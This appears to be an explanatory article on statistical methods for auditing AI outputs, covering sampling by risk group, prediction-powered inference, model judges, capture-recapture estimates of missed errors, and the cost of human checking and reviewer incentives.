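The random sample looks like a waste of $10,000. The machine missed 200 errors among 989,210 unflagged outputs, so 2,000 random checks will find 0.4 of them on average, and will find none two times out of three.

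Finding none is weak evidence about how many errors the machine missed. By the rule of three, the error rate among the unflagged outputs could still be as high as 0.15%, or nearly 1,500 errors. The machine caught 800 errors, but that could be as little as 35% of the total. For a 95% chance of finding even one missed error, people would have to read about 14,800 unflagged outputs, which would cost $74,000, almost the whole budget.

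The sample is better at revealing a large fault that the machine doesn't detect. Suppose an update to the system adds 5,000 errors of a new kind and the machine flags none of them. The 2,000 sample checks would then include about ten of these errors.

Samples also add up over time. If the system produces a million outputs a month, a year's samples come to 24,000 outputs, which should contain about five missed errors. If reviewers found five, the estimate would be between about 70 and 480 missed errors a month, provided that neither the system nor the machine check changed during the year.

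### Sampling by risk group

The organisation can get more from the same 2,000 checks by dividing the unflagged outputs into groups. Suppose the machine scores each output, and 100,000 of the unflagged ones have doubtful scores. These contain 160 of the missed errors, and the other 889,210 contain 40.

To estimate the total number of errors as precisely as possible, the number of checks in each group should be proportional to

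group size × spread ÷ √(cost of one check).

The spread is the standard deviation of the results within the group. If a share *p* of the group's outputs is wrong, the spread is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is largest when half are wrong and zero when all or none are. Checking many outputs in a group where nearly all are sound therefore adds little information. *TS-Neyman* (2026) traces the version of the rule that ignores costs to a 1934 paper by the statistician Jerzy Neyman. *Index-Assisted Stratified Sampling for Online Aggregation* (2026) derives the version with unequal costs.

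In the example, the spread is about 0.04 in the doubtful group and 0.0067 in the other. If every check costs $5, the rule puts about 800 checks in the doubtful group and 1,200 in the other, whereas a sample proportional to group size would put about 200 and 1,800. The rule gives roughly half the variance of the proportional sample, so 2,000 checks estimate about as precisely as 4,000 proportional ones. If a doubtful output cost $20 to check, the same $10,000 would pay for 286 checks in that group and 855 in the other.

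An organisation that only wanted to find errors would put all 2,000 checks in the doubtful group, where they would find about three.

In practice the organisation doesn't know the spreads beforehand, and guessing them badly can make the estimate less accurate. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested this on 19 systems that answer questions and cite evidence. They used a model's confidence in its own scores to decide how many answers people should check in each group. Compared with sampling each group in proportion to its size, the effect on the estimate's mean squared error ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In one of the bad cases, the rule cut the checks on the model's top group from 25 to five because the model was almost certain that the evidence supported those answers, but people had found 23% of them unsupported.

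Liu and colleagues recommend starting with score groups and a proportional sample from each. On their data about which of two answers people prefer, this reduced the squared error by 7% to 38% compared with sampling without score groups. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) also found little reason to do anything more elaborate. To estimate how often GPT-5.5 answered exam questions correctly, they used 200 checked answers, grouped by the model's stated confidence. The typical error was 4.56 percentage points with equal numbers from each group, 2.46 with proportional numbers and 2.41 with the best possible allocation.

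A more adaptive method can learn the spreads as results come in. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) presents one that also gives more weight to tasks where accuracy matters more. In simulations, it needed up to 22.7% fewer human labels than an even split, but on a real survey with 68 questions it needed at most 4.5% fewer. The gains are largest when tasks differ a lot in importance, cost and difficulty.

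Every output must have some chance of a human check, whatever rule is used to choose which outputs to check. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) builds this into its method and weights each human check by the inverse of its probability, so the result for an output that had a one-in-100 chance of a check counts for 100 similar outputs. Weighting can't account for outputs that had no chance of a check. If an organisation checks only the outputs for which the machine reports low confidence, it can't learn how often the machine is wrong when it reports high confidence.

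### Prediction-powered inference

When a machine has labelled every output, its labels can help estimate the error rate even though some are wrong. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes how to use them without assuming they are correct. The organisation averages the machine's labels over all outputs, has people check a random sample, and adds the average difference in that sample (human label minus machine label). Adding this difference corrects the machine's bias whatever its cause.

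Suppose a machine flags 22,000 of 100,000 outputs as wrong, or 22%. People check 400 of the outputs at random and find 80 errors. The machine had flagged 88 of those 400, missing eight errors and wrongly flagging 16 sound outputs. It therefore overstated the sample's error rate by (16 − 8)/400, or 2 percentage points, and subtracting that from 22% gives a corrected estimate of 20%.

The human sample alone also gives 20%, but less precisely. If people check *n* outputs and the machine labels *N*, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

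variance of (human − machine)/*n* + variance of machine labels/*N*.

The second term is tiny when *N* is large. The first is small if the machine usually agrees with people, because most of the differences are then zero. Here, the variance of the differences is 0.0596, compared with 0.16 for the human labels. The 95% margin of error falls from 3.9 percentage points to 2.4, about what a human-only sample of 1,060 would give.

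Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues acknowledge that survey statisticians had long known this calculation as the difference estimator. They extended the approach to medians, regression and other quantities.

The method can make the estimated number of errors less precise when errors are rare. In the million-output example, the machine disagrees with people on 10,190 outputs, although only 1,000 are wrong. If the organisation checked only a random sample of the whole batch, the variance formula in Chen, Lu and colleagues' *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives about ten times the variance of using the human checks alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by multiplying the machine's labels by a factor that depends on how useful they are. Here the best factor would be about 0.07, and the labels would then reduce the variance by only about 6%, even though the machine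 is very good at finding errors.

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues turn this into a spending rule. If the machine's average squared error is about as large as the variance of the human labels, the organisation should drop the machine and pay people for every label. Otherwise, the best share for people to check depends on the machine's accuracy and the price of each kind of check. With the figures from the 20% case, and with a human check costing $5 and a machine check $0.002, people should check about 1.5% of the outputs that the machine labels.

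### Using model judges

Researchers also apply these corrections to AI models that judge the outputs of other models. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) describes work at Amazon on whether search results are relevant. With 30 human-labelled searches, the standard error was 4.45. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's judgments on 60,000 searches reduced it to 3.50, about what 48 human-labelled searches would give.

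The model's judgments cost $946, or more than $50 for each of the 18 human labels they replaced. But Divekar found that 3,000 searches worked nearly as well as 60,000. At the same price per search, 3,000 would cost about $47, or less than $3 per label replaced.

Amazon used 100 human labels and 8,400 model judgments to rank three versions of a live search system. A test on customers confirmed the ranking, and the best version raised daily sales by about 4%. The model's judgments alone could not separate the three versions, because the model rated them all too highly.

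Choi and colleagues got less encouraging results when they had eight models judge one another's answers to exam questions. Only six of the 56 pairings of a judge and a judged model would have reduced the number of human labels needed on a text benchmark, and none would have on a benchmark with images. A judge can score well by accepting most answers from a model that is usually right. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it as the judge would have required four times as many human labels as checking a random sample.

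Choi and colleagues correct for how often the judge accepts right and wrong answers. Chen and colleagues prove that this method is less precise than prediction-powered inference in large samples, so Choi and colleagues may understate what model judges could save. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the same kind of correction and finds that it can do better than human labels alone if the judge is accurate enough.

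Grouping outputs by score and correcting with the machine's labels use much of the same information. After Liu and colleagues divided each set of outputs into ten score groups, even the best linear correction reduced the squared error by only another 1% to 5%. An organisation can therefore get most of the benefit from the grouped sample, which is simpler to explain to an auditor.

### Estimating what both channels missed

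Reviewers can use complaints and machine flags together to estimate how many errors both missed. Ecologists use a similar method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a population. They catch some fish, mark them and release them, then see what share of a second catch is marked. If a fifth of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a fifth of the population.

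Suppose that 50 of the 510 review requests concern real errors, and that the machine had also flagged 40 of those errors. The machine therefore caught 80% of the errors people complained about. If it caught the same share of all errors, the 800 errors it caught imply a total of 1,000. The machine and the requests together found 810, so about 190 remain undetected.

The calculation works only if people can complain about outputs that the machine has flagged. If the organisation corrects flagged outputs before anyone sees them, nobody complains about those errors and the overlap is zero. To avoid this, the organisation would have to record the flags and delay the corrections, which is acceptable for a bad film recommendation but not for a wrongly stopped benefit.

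With only 50 complaints, chance alone would allow a total anywhere from about 900 to 1,200. That range is still much narrower than the one from the random sample, which allowed nearly 1,500 missed errors. But the random sample doesn't depend on the two channels finding errors independently, which they often don't.

Suppose that half of the 1,000 errors are obvious and half are subtle. The machine catches 95% of the obvious ones and 65% of the subtle ones, while people complain about 9% and 1% respectively. The machine still catches 800 and people still complain about 50, but the overlap rises to 46. The estimated total falls to about 870, which implies that 66 errors were missed by both, when the true number is 196.

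This dependence is especially likely if the developer trained the machine on past complaints, because the machine will be best at finding the errors that people already report. The same doubt applies to OpenAI's monitor, which had flagged every case that employees reported, so this method would give an estimate of zero cases missed by both.

Dependence can also make the estimate too high. This happens when people complain mostly about errors that the machine tends to miss, because the overlap shrinks. An overlap of 25 instead of 40 would put the total at 1,600. A low estimate is therefore poor evidence that few errors remain, but a high one is at least a good reason to pay for a larger random sample.

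### When checking is worth its cost

An AI system saves money only if checking its work and redoing the bad output costs less than doing all the work by hand. Suppose a report takes $40 of a person's time to write, and 10% of the AI system's reports need rewriting from scratch. If a check costs $10, checking every report and rewriting the bad ones costs an average of $14 per report, which saves the organisation $26. If a check costs $36, because the reader has to redo most of the analysis, the average rises to $40 and the system saves nothing.

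In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) argues that this ratio matters more than accuracy. Ahuja measured how much output people would have to check in six kinds of financial paperwork to leave errors in no more than 1% of items. When a tool gave no indication of its confidence, people had to check everything. When it had to cite its sources and state its confidence, they could start with the least certain items and stop after 49%, which kept errors within the limit in 17 of 20 test configurations. Having the tool check its own work reduced the share to 44%, but kept errors within the limit in 16 of 20 configurations and took 2.3 times as long as the plain tool.

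Reviewing 49% of the reports at $36 each would average about $18 across all reports, plus at most $4 for rewriting, which would make the system worthwhile again. But this is a small study by one independent researcher, mostly on artificial documents. When the tools summarised real company filings, their stated confidence was hardly better than chance at separating right from wrong statements. An organisation that didn't review the half of those summaries with the highest stated confidence would have had little protection against errors.

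Reviewers also need a reason to check carefully. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School modelled how motivating them becomes more expensive as AI improves. Suppose a careful check takes effort that a reviewer values at $1 and finds 80% of the errors, and the employer pays a bonus whenever the final output is correct. If the AI system is wrong 10% of the time, checking raises the chance of a bonus by 8 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $12.50 to be worth the effort. At an error rate of 1%, it must be at least $125, and at 0.1%, at least $1,250. The employer has to pay this bonus on nearly every output, because nearly all of them are correct.

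*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves more generally that if pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of keeping reviewers attentive grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary written with the help of generative AI, adds that managers may rationally choose a less reliable system, or accept occasional failures and give up on human review.

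These models assume that people respond only to money, but many reviewers care about their work for other reasons. In these models, an employer could reduce the cost by having a machine select doubtful outputs, which raises the error rate among the outputs people read. At the 7% error rate among flagged outputs in the budget example, the bonus would fall from $1,250 to about $17. The employer could also plant known errors in 5% of the outputs and pay $25 for each one a reviewer catches. That would average $1 per output, enough to cover the reviewer's effort however rarely the AI system itself made errors.

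### How well do monitoring tools work?

The budget depends heavily on the assumption that the machine catches 80% of errors, and buyers will often have little evidence for such a figure. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources. Of the 78 that presented an approach or tool, 45 gave no formal evaluation, 24 tested it only offline or under controlled conditions, and nine evaluated it in live production. For generative AI, most of the evidence came from outside academic research and included many claims by vendors about their own products.

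Suppose the machine in the example really caught only 50% of errors, not 80%. People reading its flags would confirm 500 errors instead of 800. The organisation could easily conclude that its AI system had improved, and the random sample would hardly correct that impression, since it would contain about one missed error instead of 0.4. Running 100 known errors through the machine would cost 20 cents, plus the work of preparing them, and would make the difference in catch rate obvious.
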